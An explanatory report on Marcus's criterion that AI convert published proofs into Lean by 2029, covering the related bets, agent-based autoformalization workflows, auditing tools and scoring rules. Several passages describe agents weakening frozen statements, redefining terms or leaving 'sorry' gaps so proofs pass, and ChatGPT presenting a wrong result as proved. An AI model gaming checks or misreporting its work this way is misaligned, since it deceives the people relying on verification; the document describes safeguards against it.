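# Gary Marcus's criterion that AI convert published mathematical proofs into checkable form by 2029

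## The criterion, the two bets and Marcus's reasons

In an open letter of 31 May 2022, *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus named five tasks that he predicted AI would still be unable to do in 2029. The fifth was to start from "arbitrary proofs" that mathematicians have published in ordinary language and put them into symbols, in a form "suitable for symbolic verification". In other words, AI would have to turn any published proof, written in the usual mix of prose and formulas, into a version that another program can check step by step. The test has no settled name, so this report calls it "the proof criterion".

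Marcus, a long-standing critic of the methods behind current AI, wrote the criterion as one part of a bet on artificial general intelligence (AGI) that he offered to Musk, who never took it up. By AGI he meant any intelligence that is "flexible and general" and at least about as resourceful and reliable as a person's. In December 2024 Marcus used the criterion again in a bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, which runs until the end of 2027.

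### Proof assistants and autoformalization

A proof assistant is a program in which people write definitions, theorems and proofs as code, and which checks that every logical step follows from what came before. The most relevant one here is Lean, which dates from 2013. According to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), Lean appeals to mathematicians because it spares them much of the repeated checking by hand that a long proof otherwise requires. Marcus doesn't name a particular program, so a conversion into Isabelle, an older proof assistant, would also count.

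A small example comes from a school word problem that Davis (2023), in *Mathematics, word problems, common sense, and artificial intelligence*, reproduces. The girls at a school line up in rows of eight and seven are left over; how many are left over if they line up in rows of four? Without the girls, the theorem is that if a natural number n leaves remainder 7 on division by 8, it leaves remainder 3 on division by 4. The proof takes one line: n is 8k + 7 for some k, and 8k + 7 = 4(2k + 1) + 3. In Lean the theorem and a proof look like this:

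```
theorem left_over (n : Nat) (h : n % 8 = 7) : n % 4 = 3 := by
  omega
```

The first line states the theorem. It introduces a natural number n and an assumption, h, that n has remainder 7 when divided by 8 (the percent sign gives the remainder). The claim comes after the last single colon. The second line proves the claim by calling omega, a tactic for simple arithmetic with whole numbers. Tactics are small programs that build proofs.

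Users do not have to trust omega. According to Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions*, running a tactic produces an explicit proof in Lean's underlying logic, which Lean passes to the kernel, a small core program that accepts or rejects it. A bug in a tactic can make a proof fail, but it cannot make a sound kernel accept a false theorem. The same is true of any other tool that writes Lean code, including a language model. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in a set of MIT lecture notes titled *Lean*, give this design, in which a small trusted program checks proofs from untrusted sources, as the reason Lean suits AI-assisted mathematics.

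Real proofs rely on earlier results, which must already be in Lean. In 2017, volunteers began collecting these results in a shared library, Mathlib, to cover as much pure mathematics as possible, up to research level. By May 2025, Mathlib held more than 210,000 theorems and 100,000 definitions, according to the encyclopedia article *Lean (proof assistant)*.

Autoformalization is the automatic translation of mathematics written for people into the language of a proof assistant. It was at an early stage when Marcus published his letter. Davis describes an experiment from the same month in which Yuhuai Wu and colleagues had two language models, PaLM and Codex, translate competition problems into Isabelle. The translation was perfect 25 percent of the time. That figure depends on people checking the translations correctly, and Davis found an error in one that Wu and colleagues had marked as right.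 In the original problem, two people at different points on a map walk to the nearest point equidistant from both of them, then go straight up the map together to meet a third, and the question is how far up they walk. The answer is 5, but the Isabelle version asserts that the two people's direct distances to the third add up to 5, when they add up to about 34.

That error would have surfaced as soon as anyone tried to prove the formal statement, because the statement is false. A mistranslation that happens to be true is a bigger problem, since the kernel checks only the code and would accept a proof of it. The experiment also covered only statements, while the proof criterion requires the proof as well.

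### The offer to Musk

The occasion for the letter was a tweet. Musk had told Jack Dorsey, a co-founder of Twitter, that AGI would most likely be here by 2029, and Marcus answered the next day with an offer to bet against it and a set of terms. Because "AGI" is too vague a term to settle a bet, he replaced it with five predictions, each of something AI would not be able to do in 2029:

1. watch a movie and give an accurate account of what is going on, including the characters' conflicts and motives;
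2. read a novel and reliably answer questions about it that go beyond the literal text;
3. work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen;
4. reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language, or by talking with a non-expert (gluing existing libraries together does not count);
5. convert arbitrary published proofs into checkable form.

Marcus ordered the list from tasks most people find easiest to tasks that require a high degree of expertise. The order is therefore not a forecast of when AI will manage each task, and people on Twitter soon began guessing which one AI would manage first.

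Marcus loses the bet if AI can do at least three of the five tasks and wins otherwise, so he could win even if AI fully meets the proof criterion. In June 2024 he clarified in an addition to the letter that a single system must do all three, since three separate systems "would obviously not count as general". A program built only to write Lean code could still meet the proof criterion, but it would not count towards Musk's side of the bet unless it could also, say, follow a film and a novel.

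Marcus proposed a stake of $100,000. The author Vivek Wadhwa matched it, others joined, and the pool reached $500,000 within days, according to the Fortune article *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022). Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of the Long Now Foundation, offered to host the bet on its website next to an older one between Ray Kurzweil and Mitch Kapor. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, said he was happy with Marcus's definition of AGI. Neither the Fortune article of 3 June nor the update Marcus added to his letter on 7 June mentions an answer from Musk.

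Matthew Barnett turned all five of Marcus's predictions into questions on the forecasting site Metaculus, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 6/14/22* (2022). Marcus gave the deadline as "in 2029", which Astral Codex Ten paraphrased as "before 2029", whereas Metaculus' *Will an AI be able to take arbitrary proofs* has a deadline of before 2030. The Metaculus deadline fits Marcus's words better because it includes all of 2029. Forecasters on that question now put the chance above 95 percent.

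### The bet with Brundage

In April 2024 Musk made a stronger prediction, that AI smarter than any single human would probably arrive around the end of 2025. Marcus offered to bet him $1 million against it, and Musk again did not reply. In *Superhuman AGI is not nigh*, Marcus published a new list of things he doubted AI could do by then. The list ranges from tidying an unfamiliar house to making Nobel-level discoveries, but it does not include converting proofs.

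The bet that someone did accept combines the two lists. On 30 December 2024, Marcus and Brundage set out ten tasks in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, with the proof criterion as the tenth. Brundage had left OpenAI that October after six years there. If AI systems can perform eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice; otherwise Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. At face value, those odds make sense for Brundage only if he is at least 91 percent sure of winning. The two men write that the odds reflect Brundage's confidence and don't imply that Marcus lacks confidence. Both have also promised to donate their own sum whoever wins, so in effect the result decides who picks the charities.

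Marcus and Brundage dropped cooking, driving, babysitting and the other physical tasks because they did not want the result to depend on unpredictable advances in hardware, and because Brundage had paid less attention to robotics. The remaining tasks are watching films, reading novels, writing short biographies and obituaries, learning new video games, drafting legal briefs, writing the 10,000 lines of code, producing books, screenplays and scientific discoveries of prize-winning quality, and converting proofs. Marcus and Brundage say that four of these are within reach of ordinary adults, two need an expert, and four "push to the limits of the most proficient humans". If the list follows that order, the proof criterion belongs to the top group, with the Pulitzer, Oscar and Nobel tasks. That placement seems slightly odd, since anyone converting a published proof starts with its main idea.

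A panel of judges, whom both men must approve, will have wide discretion to decide whether each task is technically feasible at modest cost. The suggested figures are a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of effort. A task does not fail just because no company has attempted it. A system may be tailored somewhat to a task, but ten entirely separate systems are not acceptable. This is looser than the Musk offer, which required a single system. The three prize-level tasks must also be done "with little or no human involvement", a condition that the proof criterion does not include. A footnote narrows "arbitrary" to 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, all of which the system must convert.

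### Why proofs?

Marcus does not argue for this item in particular anywhere in the 2022 letter. The five "things" of its title are Musk's poor record with dates, the problem of rare cases, the breadth of intelligence, the lack of a good method for building complex cognitive systems, and the need for clear criteria. The predictions come under the last of these, and Marcus does not comment on the one about proofs. Any link between that prediction and the rest of the letter is an inference, and some links are stronger than others.

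The criterion is probably most closely linked to Marcus's complaint about rare cases. He argues that AI gets plenty of data on everyday situations and very little on unusual ones, so a system looks nearly finished until something odd happens. His examples are cars that drive well in clear weather in Palo Alto but badly in snow, and a Tesla that hit a $3 million jet when its owner summoned it across a mostly empty airport. People can reason through situations they have never met. A research proof is unfamiliar almost by definition, because it has to be new to be published, and since the criterion covers "arbitrary" proofs, a system that handles only the common kinds would not meet it. Formal mathematics was also scarce in training data. Davis notes that Wu and colleagues put ten worked examples into each prompt because the models had presumably seen little Isabelle.

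Marcus also contrasts reasoning with reliance on big data. A proof assistant is a fairly natural test of this, because fluent text doesn't help a proof pass. Davis's paper gives a good example from January 2023, when he asked ChatGPT to sketch a proof of Fermat's little theorem, which is that a^p and a leave the same remainder when divided by p, for any prime p and whole number a. ChatGPT stated the theorem and set up an induction correctly. It then assumed without justification that a − 1 is divisible by p, a step at which Lean would have rejected the proof. It ended with a different statement from the one it needed and presented that as the intended result.

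The argument from breadth supports the list as a whole more than any single entry. Marcus quotes the psychologists Chaz Firestone and Brian Scholl, who hold that the mind is not one thing and that its parts work in different ways. Someone who believes this will want a test with very different tasks. Formal proof is very different from cooking, and that may have been reason enough to include it.

Reliability is harder to connect to the prediction about proofs. It is part of Marcus's definition of AGI, and the word "reliably" appears in his predictions about novels and code but not in the one about proofs. The word may seem unnecessary there because proofs are verified, but verification also lets an unreliable system pass. A model that gets a proof wrong nine times out of ten can keep trying until the kernel accepts an attempt. (No such check exists for the statement of the theorem, as the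 map problem showed.) Success on proofs would therefore be weaker evidence of reliability than success on novels, where no kernel catches the system's mistakes. Marcus mentions program verification once in the letter, as something that "might eventually help" with the difficulty of debugging deep learning, but that remark is about making AI systems trustworthy and has no bearing on mathematics.

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University and Marcus's co-author on the book *Rebooting AI*, is a better guide to the thinking behind the item. Marcus says in the letter that he adapted the five predictions from something he and Davis had just written for a person working with Metaculus, and according to the text of the Brundage bet, Davis "originally framed the math challenge". Davis knew the field. In a 2019 paper, summarized in his *Paper Abstracts*, he starts from the success of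 software at validating extremely difficult proofs and considers what it would take to do something comparable for elementary physics.

His 2023 paper, which he finished about eight months after the letter, is mostly about why AI of the time failed at simple word problems. Near the end he asks whether such failures matter for advanced mathematics, and he separates two tasks. The first is finding a formal proof of a statement already in formal language. Davis doubts that a lack of common sense will hold AI back there, and he points to chess programs, which play very well although none could discuss an article in a chess journal. The second is reading and understanding mathematical articles written by people. He conjectures, "with much less confidence", that the lack of common sense will matter there, because following a long proof seems to draw on a basic understanding of the world. He expects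 proofs that rely on the reader's visual or spatial sense to be especially hard, and he thinks AI may well learn to write readable proofs before it learns to read them.

Davis was not writing about the bet, and he says he knows of no study of how people read proofs. Still, his distinction explains the criterion better than anything in the letter does. The criterion tests whether an AI can read proofs, so an AI does not meet it just by proving new theorems or winning medals. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, with 35 points out of 42, and Marcus called the results impressive in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?* The contestants had to solve problems, however, not convert published proofs. The criterion may not work as a reading test for a strong enough prover, which could take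 a correct formal statement of the theorem, ignore the published argument and find its own proof.

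## How a published proof is converted into code a computer can check

By the autumn of 2026, some mathematicians were leaving most of the conversion to teams of AI agents. Scott Armstrong, one such mathematician at the CNRS and Sorbonne Université, described his procedure that October in *Autoformalization is now very easy* (2026) and published the instruction files his agents follow. He pays for the agents with $200 subscriptions, leaves them running on a server, and got a Lean proof of a well-known theorem about fluid flow in roughly 48 hours. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) describes a tool that does the same job but, unlike Armstrong's agents, stops whenever a decision depends on what the original paper's author meant.

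### Choosing a source and mapping it

Armstrong begins by putting the written mathematics in a folder. When he wants to formalize a particular theorem and any proof will do, he collects several papers or books and has an agent look for the proof that will be most convenient to formalize. Another agent audits the choice, and a third writes a detailed outline called the blueprint. When he already has a decent paper, he skips these steps. The proof criterion concerns given papers, so it doesn't allow a choice of proof.

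Choosing a different argument from the published one can save a lot of work, because a proof that is short on paper may rest on results that are hard to formalize. Lee (2026), in *(auto)formalization, but why*, describes a project on sphere packing that follows nearly all of Maryna Viazovska's published proof. One part of her proof depends on technical results that would have taken a long time to formalize, so the project's members found a more direct argument for that part.

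An orchestrating agent then oversees construction of a dependency graph, which has a node for each statement in the proof and an arrow wherever one statement relies on another. The graph lets agents work on different lemmas at once (up to twelve agents in Armstrong) and shows where the proof depends on results from elsewhere. PaperFormalizer builds its graph from the paper's LaTeX source and gives each cited result its own node. An agent then looks up the cited works and flags any place where the paper relies on a citation for more than the source supports.

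Published proofs leave much of what they rely on unstated. Ma (2026), in *Natural-Language Mathematical Statements to Formal Statements*, gives the integral sign as an example. Before anyone can write the integral of f from a to b in Lean, they have to decide whether it is a Riemann integral, a Lebesgue integral, an oriented integral that changes sign when a and b are swapped, or something else. When the context settles such a question, PaperFormalizer's reviewing agent picks the most plausible reading and records it as an explicit assumption. Otherwise the run waits for the author. When the developers tried the tool on one of their own papers, which has seven results about the effects of a treatment in extreme events, the run recorded 94 readings.

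The reviewing agent also looks for errors, and it may report a result as wrong only if it finds a counterexample. Five of the seven results did not hold as printed. The most important of these was a formula for the effect of the treatment when unobserved noise takes extreme values. The paper assumes that, among subjects with the same recorded characteristics, treatment is independent of how each subject would fare with or without it. But the proof needs roughly the same independence among subjects who also share the same noise, which does not follow from that assumption. The agent constructed a case that satisfies every printed assumption, in which the formula gives 3/2 and the true effect is 3/4. The developers accepted a repair that keeps the formula and adds the missing condition, along with a few smaller ones.

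An error like this usually has several possible repairs, and the one that changes least may give up the part of the result that the author cares about most, so the developers keep the author involved. Armstrong can choose the repair himself when he converts his own papers, but an AI that has to convert an arbitrary paper may have no author to ask. PaperFormalizer also has a fully automatic mode that always follows the agent's recommendation, though the developers suggest it only for a first pass.

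### Writing the statements and freezing them

Armstrong's agents next write the main theorems and key lemmas in Lean and freeze them so that no agent can change them. Otherwise, an agent that could not prove a statement could add an assumption or weaken the conclusion until it found a proof, and the kernel would accept the result. PaperFormalizer likewise writes all the statements before it fills in any proofs, and it checks each statement against the paper.

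A frozen statement may have been wrong from the start. Zhang (2026), in *Sage*, lists some common faults: a missing hypothesis, a slightly altered bound, or a statement that is true only because it applies to nothing. *Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, from a university course, gives an example of the last fault. The original claim is that every prime above 2 is odd, but the Lean version is about primes that equal 4. There are none, so the theorem holds and Lean accepts a proof of it.

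Other mistakes become apparent as soon as someone attempts a proof, as with the map problem that Davis found. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, his blog about Lean, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives the example of a version of Fermat's Last Theorem which states that aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b and c and all n ≥ 3. This version is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

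### A wrong statement with a valid proof

An overlooked zero can also make a statement too easy to prove. A basic fact of analysis is that for any positive number ε, however small, there is a natural number N with 1/N < ε. On paper nobody needs to add that N isn't 0, because 1/0 has no meaning. In Lean it has a value. Mathlib's functions return something for every input, and the convention for division by zero is that the answer is zero. The following translation therefore compiles, given a first line that imports Mathlib:

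```
theorem small_fraction (ε : ℝ) (h : 0 < ε) :
    ∃ N : ℕ, 1 / (N : ℝ) < ε := by
  exact ⟨0, by simpa using h⟩
```

The first line introduces a real number ε and an assumption, h, that it is positive. The second is the claim that there exists (∃) a natural number N with 1/N less than ε. Writing N as `(N : ℝ)` makes Lean treat it as a real number, so that the division doesn't round down. The last line is the proof, which uses 0 as the value of N. Lean simplifies 1/0 to 0, which leaves 0 < ε to prove, and this is the assumption h.

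Nothing is wrong with the proof. The trouble is that the theorem no longer has anything to do with large numbers or small fractions. A reader can catch this without understanding the last line, by stopping at the division sign, asking whether the denominator could be zero, and trying that value. The correction goes in the second line:

```
    ∃ N : ℕ, 0 < N ∧ 1 / (N : ℝ) < ε
```

N now also has to be positive (∧ means "and"), so the old proof fails and a new one has to produce an N larger than 1/ε. Readers have to watch for other conventions like this in Mathlib, where the logarithm of 0 is 0 and subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0.

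If `small_fraction` were a lemma in a longer proof, the mistake would probably surface when a later step needed a positive N and the lemma didn't provide one. A paper's main theorem has no later step to expose such a mistake, so it needs the most careful reading. Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor (2026), in *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, practice with a game in which a language model translates a theorem twice, once correctly and once with a subtle error, and the players have to find the error. The skill does not seem to take long to learn. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, estimates that about ten hours of classes were enough for him to check the formalizations of his own papers with confidence.

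Some differences from the original are deliberate. The Lean version of *Homogenization at a polynomial scale in high contrast* (2026), a paper by Armstrong and two colleagues, covers Theorems A and B in full. It sets one term in Theorem C to zero, and it proves Theorem D only for cubes in suitable coordinates, though the original covers a broad class of regions. The paper lists these restrictions, but someone who heard only that it "has been formalized in Lean" would not know of them.

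### Building what Mathlib lacks

According to Taylor, Mathlib covers most of undergraduate mathematics, a substantial part of graduate mathematics and selected research topics. Research papers often rely on theory that Mathlib lacks, and agents have to formalize that theory before they can start on the paper itself. *Formalization of De Giorgi-Nash-Moser Theory in Lean* (Armstrong and Kempe, 2026) describes a case from April 2026. The theory, from around 1960, shows that solutions of certain equations are continuous even when the coefficients are very rough. Its proofs use Sobolev spaces, which are collections of functions that have derivatives only in a weak, averaged sense. Nobody had formalized these spaces on bounded regions using weak derivatives, and doing so took about 20,000 lines of Lean.

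Part of that length comes from arguments that textbooks treat as routine. Mathlib had the necessary inequalities for functions on all of space, but the theorem concerns functions on a ball. Armstrong and Kempe therefore needed an explicit way to extend a function beyond the ball so that it still had weak derivatives, and verifying this extension became one of the longest parts of the library. Textbooks also state that a weak derivative exists and then use it. In Lean, later steps must all refer to the same derivative, so the library stores each function together with a particular one.

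Building the missing material may be the main remaining technical obstacle. *AutoformBench* (Cabannes, 2026) finds that success depends more on whether a model can do this than on the field of mathematics.

An agent needs time to write missing lemmas, but the kernel then checks them. Missing definitions are riskier because a wrong definition can compile and still change the meaning of every theorem that uses it. Freezing the text of a theorem does not help if the definitions behind it are wrong. A reader may have to check a huge amount of code. Buzzard's post on Xena mentions a Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, that needs over 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib.

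Armstrong partly solves this problem in the formalization that accompanies *Coarse ellipticity and De Giorgi-Nash-Moser theory in the optimal range* (2026), which came from the same kind of workflow. The agents restated the main theorems using only Mathlib's definitions and proved in Lean that the restatements follow from the project's versions. A reader then needs to trust only Mathlib's definitions, which experts have checked. This helps less with something like the Hodge conjecture, whose statement would be too long to read comfortably if written entirely in Mathlib's terms.

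Instead of building a theory, a formalization can use a known result without formally proving it. Such a result is called an assumed theorem. PaperFormalizer usually assumes the results that a paper cites from elsewhere, because formalizing them can be too slow and expensive, and it lists them in its report. (The paper on coarse ellipticity has no assumed theorems, because everything it cites is either in Mathlib or proved in the formalization.) Assumed theorems can also be proved later. According to *A Formalization of the Mean-Field Derivation of the Vlasov Equation* (2026), four researchers who formalized a model from quantum field theory first released it with three classical results assumed, and have since filled in the proofs. A judge would have to decide whether a conversion that still contains assumed theorems satisfies the proof criterion.

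### Writing the proofs

Once the statements are settled, agents write proofs, compile them, read the error messages and try again. Armstrong gives most of this work to GPT-6 Luna, a cheap model that gets about 80 percent of it right, and has stronger models fix the rest. *Formalization of Landau damping in the Vlasov–Poisson equations in Lean* (2026) reports that agents struggle to reason directly in Lean, and recommends that they work out the argument in ordinary language whenever they get stuck.

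Such snags are common where the published proof skips a step. A human reader may accept "clearly" or "a similar argument shows", but Lean reports an unproved goal, and the agent has to supply the argument. If it fails repeatedly, the step may be too hard for the model, Mathlib may lack a lemma, or the statement may be false, and it is not always obvious which. When the work in Lean shows that a printed statement is false, PaperFormalizer proposes going back to the review stage, and the author decides whether to do so. Armstrong and Kempe gave their models detailed blueprints in April and intervened whenever the work stalled.

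While a proof is unfinished, an agent can put the word `sorry` in its place. Abramov (2025), in *The Math Is Haunted*, calls this a universal proof because it closes any goal. Lean gives a warning but accepts the file, so an agent can test how a large project fits together before all its parts exist. An entire project can therefore compile even though a proof is missing.

The finished Lean proof may differ from the published one. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) asked ChatGPT to convert a faulty proof of a true statement into Lean. The statement is that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof wrongly factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is negative at x = 0 and so would not support the statement even if the factoring were right. ChatGPT returned a valid proof based on the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1).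 Anyone who took the Lean code as a check on the written proof would have wrongly concluded that the written proof was correct.

Bastounis and colleagues found a subtler mismatch in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. One lemma in the written paper bounds a function's derivatives using four extra derivatives of another function, while the closest Lean theorem needs five. The weaker Lean version is enough to prove the final theorem, which the kernel accepted, so the main result is secure. The lemma as printed remains unchecked, though they do not claim that the written proof is wrong.

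### Auditing the result

An auditor first has to compile the code, which can be difficult. Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, and his computer ran out of memory. He could compile it only after the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

The code may also omit the paper's main theorem, so this is worth checking. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, of which 290 had Lean code, according to Buzzard's post on Xena. In about 38 of those, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle a 1960 conjecture in algebra, but the headline theorem in its Lean code is one of the paper's corollaries, and OpenAI had not claimed otherwise.

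An auditor can check for hidden gaps by running `#print axioms`, which lists every axiom a theorem depends on, including those inherited from lemmas. A `sorry` in the theorem or anything it depends on appears in the list as `sorryAx` because, *Lecture 4 — Introduction to Lean* explains, Lean treats the placeholder as a term like any other. An assumed theorem also appears if the agent declared it as an axiom.

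The list doesn't show whether a theorem was stated correctly. For `small_fraction` it contains only Lean's three standard axioms, and the corrected theorem would give the same list, because the command has no access to the statement's intended meaning. The list also omits any theorem that an agent has assumed by writing it as a hypothesis. A theorem of the form "if Minlos's theorem holds, then this result follows" can have a complete proof without any proof of Minlos's theorem. The Lean version of PaperFormalizer's test paper has no `sorry` and no axioms beyond the standard ones, yet the rate for one term comes from a cited result that is explicitly assumed. To find that assumption, an auditor has to read the theorem's hypotheses as well as the list.

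Comparator, a tool on Lean's package index Reservoir, automates some of the audit. The auditor puts the approved statements in one file, the agents' proofs go in another, and a third file lists the permitted axioms. Comparator checks that the statements and all the definitions they use match between the first two files, that the proofs rely only on permitted axioms, and that Lean's kernel accepts the proofs. It would catch an agent that redefined a term in the theorem to make it easier to prove, but it can't detect whether the approved statement itself was bad.

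The kernel itself can have bugs, though this is much rarer. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that the kernel wrongly accepted. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, by Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), traces the error to a missing check, for which his team had a fix an hour after the bug report. According to de Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), Lean now comes with four additional kernels, and auditors can recheck a project with all of them using a single command.

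None of these tools compares the Lean statements with the paper. Armstrong uses Claude Sonnet for audits. PaperFormalizer links every condition in a Lean theorem to the sentence of the paper it comes from, so authors can confirm the match without reading the proofs. In *EconCSLib* (2026), a project on economics and computation, agents collect the important statements in one small file for each paper. A person then checks the file against the paper for mismatches and leftover assumptions.

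## How a judge would decide whether the criterion is met

Even if a judge could check each conversion perfectly, they would need to know how many an AI has to get right, and from which papers. Marcus's 2022 sentence specifies neither a sample nor a pass mark. "Arbitrary proofs" might mean every published proof, in which case one failure would decide the question in his favor. It might also mean whichever proof someone picks, so a system that usually succeeds would be good enough. No AI could meet the first standard literally, because some published proofs are wrong, and a sound proof checker rejects a faithful translation of a wrong proof.

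### The proposed rules

Marcus and Brundage narrowed the wording for their bet after Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, raised concerns about the structure of the challenge and discussed it with Davis. Their footnote doesn't say what the concerns were, but the change suggests one was that research papers cite other papers, which cite others, so an AI might have to formalize a large part of a field to convert a single proof. Under the 20-paper test, a proof qualifies only if the theorems and definitions it quotes are "already parts of existing libraries of formal math", or if the AI can reach such a library by reading at most N more pages in other papers. The AI has to convert 20 such papers, from different areas, without failing on any of them.

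The footnote gives N only as "TBA". If N is zero, judges might struggle to find 20 suitable papers in different areas, because research papers so often rely on theory that Mathlib lacks. A value of several hundred would make the test largely about building libraries. What counts as "existing" is also changing, because agents now write library code themselves. A paper that did not qualify in 2024 may well qualify by the end of 2027, if the judges accept libraries that AI wrote.

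The footnote also doesn't specify who picks the papers. Developers would be tempted to pick easy ones, so the judges should probably choose them, and they should prefer papers too recent for a formalization to have appeared in the model's training data. No panel will know 20 areas of mathematics well, but the bet allows the judges to consult anyone they like and to take months. They will still have to rely on Lean's check for most of the proofs. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral fellow in Montreal, says he believes claims that Lean has checked but calls this "basically an appeal to authority" because he has not studied the arguments and convinced himself.

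The suggested budget for the whole task is $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks, or $50,000 and half a working week per paper. That is generous compared with Armstrong's $200 subscriptions. Since a task only has to be technically feasible, the judges could in principle rule in Brundage's favor without running the test. This seems inconsistent with a footnote that describes testing a program on 20 papers, but the judges make the final decision.

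Manifold's prediction market *In 2029, will any AI be able to take an arbitrary proof* uses a looser rule. It resolves to yes if an AI can convert at least 75 percent of the proofs that appear in 2029 in the mathematics categories of arXiv, the preprint server. The market's creator originally planned to judge it personally, but Manifold now manages and resolves it. An older Manifold market, *Will an AI be able to convert recent mathematical results*, required an AI to convert only five results published since 2010 that nobody had yet verified in a proof assistant. The AI had to work from the human-written proof without any other human input.

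| Rule | Eligible proofs | Pass mark | Human help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 wording | "arbitrary" published proofs | none given | not mentioned |
| 20-paper test | papers within N pages of a formal library | 20 out of 20 | about ten person-weeks in all |
| 75 percent rule | arXiv mathematics in 2029 | 75 percent | none with the statements |
| Five-result rule | unverified results since 2010 | any five | none |

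### How far apart the rules are

Suppose a system converts each paper correctly with probability p, independently of the others. Its chance of converting all 20 is p²⁰, which is about 12 percent at p = 0.90, 36 percent at 0.95 and 82 percent at 0.99. A system with p = 0.80 satisfies the 75 percent rule but has roughly a 1 percent chance of passing the 20-paper test. A system needs a p of about 0.966 to have an even chance of passing that test.

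The five-result rule hardly measures reliability, because it doesn't limit the number of attempts. A system that succeeds on one paper in ten would have about a 98 percent chance of at least five successes if it tried 100 papers.

These comparisons use the same p, but the rules apply to different papers. The 20-paper test excludes proofs that depend on large amounts of missing theory, while the 75 percent rule includes them, along with preprints that no referee has read. A system might convert 97 percent of the papers eligible for the 20-paper test but only 60 percent of everything on arXiv. It would then have a better than even chance of passing the 20-paper test, which looks stricter, and would fail the 75 percent rule. The 75 percent rule also counts proofs rather than papers. If a typical paper has one hard theorem and nine easy lemmas, a system that fails on every main theorem could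 still convert 90 percent of the proofs.

Independence is a simplification too. The 20 papers must come from different areas, and a system is likely to be better at some areas than others. If it has a 99 percent chance on each of 18 papers and a 50 percent chance on each of the other two, its average is 94.1 percent and its chance of a perfect score is 21 percent. If it had that average chance on every paper, its chance of a perfect score would be 30 percent.

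The relevant success rate is the one after all the retries the budget allows. But retries don't help with a mistranslated statement that Lean accepts. If each of the 20 papers has five theorems, the judges must compare 100 statements with the originals, and a system that gets each statement right 99 percent of the time has only a 37 percent chance of getting them all right. The result could therefore depend on whether every theorem counts or just the main one in each paper.

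A perfect score wouldn't prove near-perfect reliability either, because a system with p = 0.86 would get one about 5 percent of the time. The bet also requires only that capable systems "exist", so several developers might try. If ten systems with p = 0.90 each took the test on their own set of papers, at least one would pass about 73 percent of the time. The judges could avoid this by naming the system they will test before they choose the papers.

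### Disputed cases

Some of the 20 papers will probably contain mistakes, as PaperFormalizer's test paper did. Judges who insisted on a literal conversion would fail the AI for the author's error. But an AI allowed to make any repair could add a condition that turns a hard theorem into an easy one. It seems fair to accept a repair that changes only the proof, since people who formalize mathematics routinely make such repairs. If the theorem is false, the AI can prove that in Lean, and the judges can replace the paper. If the AI neither proves nor refutes the theorem, the judges would have to decide whether the AI or the author was at fault. Since the pass mark is 20 out of 20, one such decision could settle the result.

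An AI may also prove the right theorem by a different argument from the published one. When a trader asked about this on Manifold, the answer was that the translation must be "true to the original". The Brundage bet has no such ruling, though the word "convert" suggests the same requirement. A judge could reasonably accept any valid proof, since most people who want a theorem checked care about whether it is true, and even careful formalizers take detours, as the sphere-packing project did. But the criterion would then test whether an AI can prove theorems rather than whether it can read them, which was what interested Davis.

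This loophole has become more realistic since Litt and Davis discussed the challenge. In March 2025 Litt bet Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Mechanize, that by 2030 AI would not be able to autonomously produce papers as good as the best few of 2025 at a cost comparable to human experts. He gave odds of 3 to 1. By February 2026 he expected to lose, according to Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026), and by August he had conceded, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* (2026). The bet was about writing papers, so his concession doesn't settle whether AI can convert them. But a system that can write such papers can presumably find its own proofs of many ordinary published theorems. To rule this out, a judge can check that the paper's main lemmas appear in the Lean code and that the final proof uses them.

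Assumed theorems are harder to rule on under the 2022 wording than under the 20-paper test. A published proof relies on cited results without proving them, so a conversion that does the same is arguably as complete as the original. Marcus also asked only for a form "suitable for" verification. But an agent can misstate a cited theorem, and a false axiom would let it prove anything in Lean. The 20-paper test largely avoids this problem because everything a paper quotes must be in a library or within N pages of one, so there is little excuse for assuming it. For the other rules, Manifold's five-result market offers a sensible precedent: it let the AI use libraries for well-known results, but not for anything the paper's authors had considered novel enough to prove themselves. A judge could treat assumed theorems similarly, allowing only those the paper cites, in the form it cites them.

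Whether people can help with the statements may be the most important of these disputes. The Brundage bet does not forbid a specialist from reading and correcting an AI's statements, and half a week per paper is enough time to do it. Someone has to check the statements anyway, and sometimes only the paper's author knows what a phrase was supposed to mean. But a person who corrects the statements is doing the part of the job where the kernel can't catch the AI's mistakes. On Manifold, the AI has to translate the statement as well. The judges of the Brundage bet could adopt a similar rule, under which people could spend the ten weeks setting up the system before they see the papers, but not working on individual theorems.

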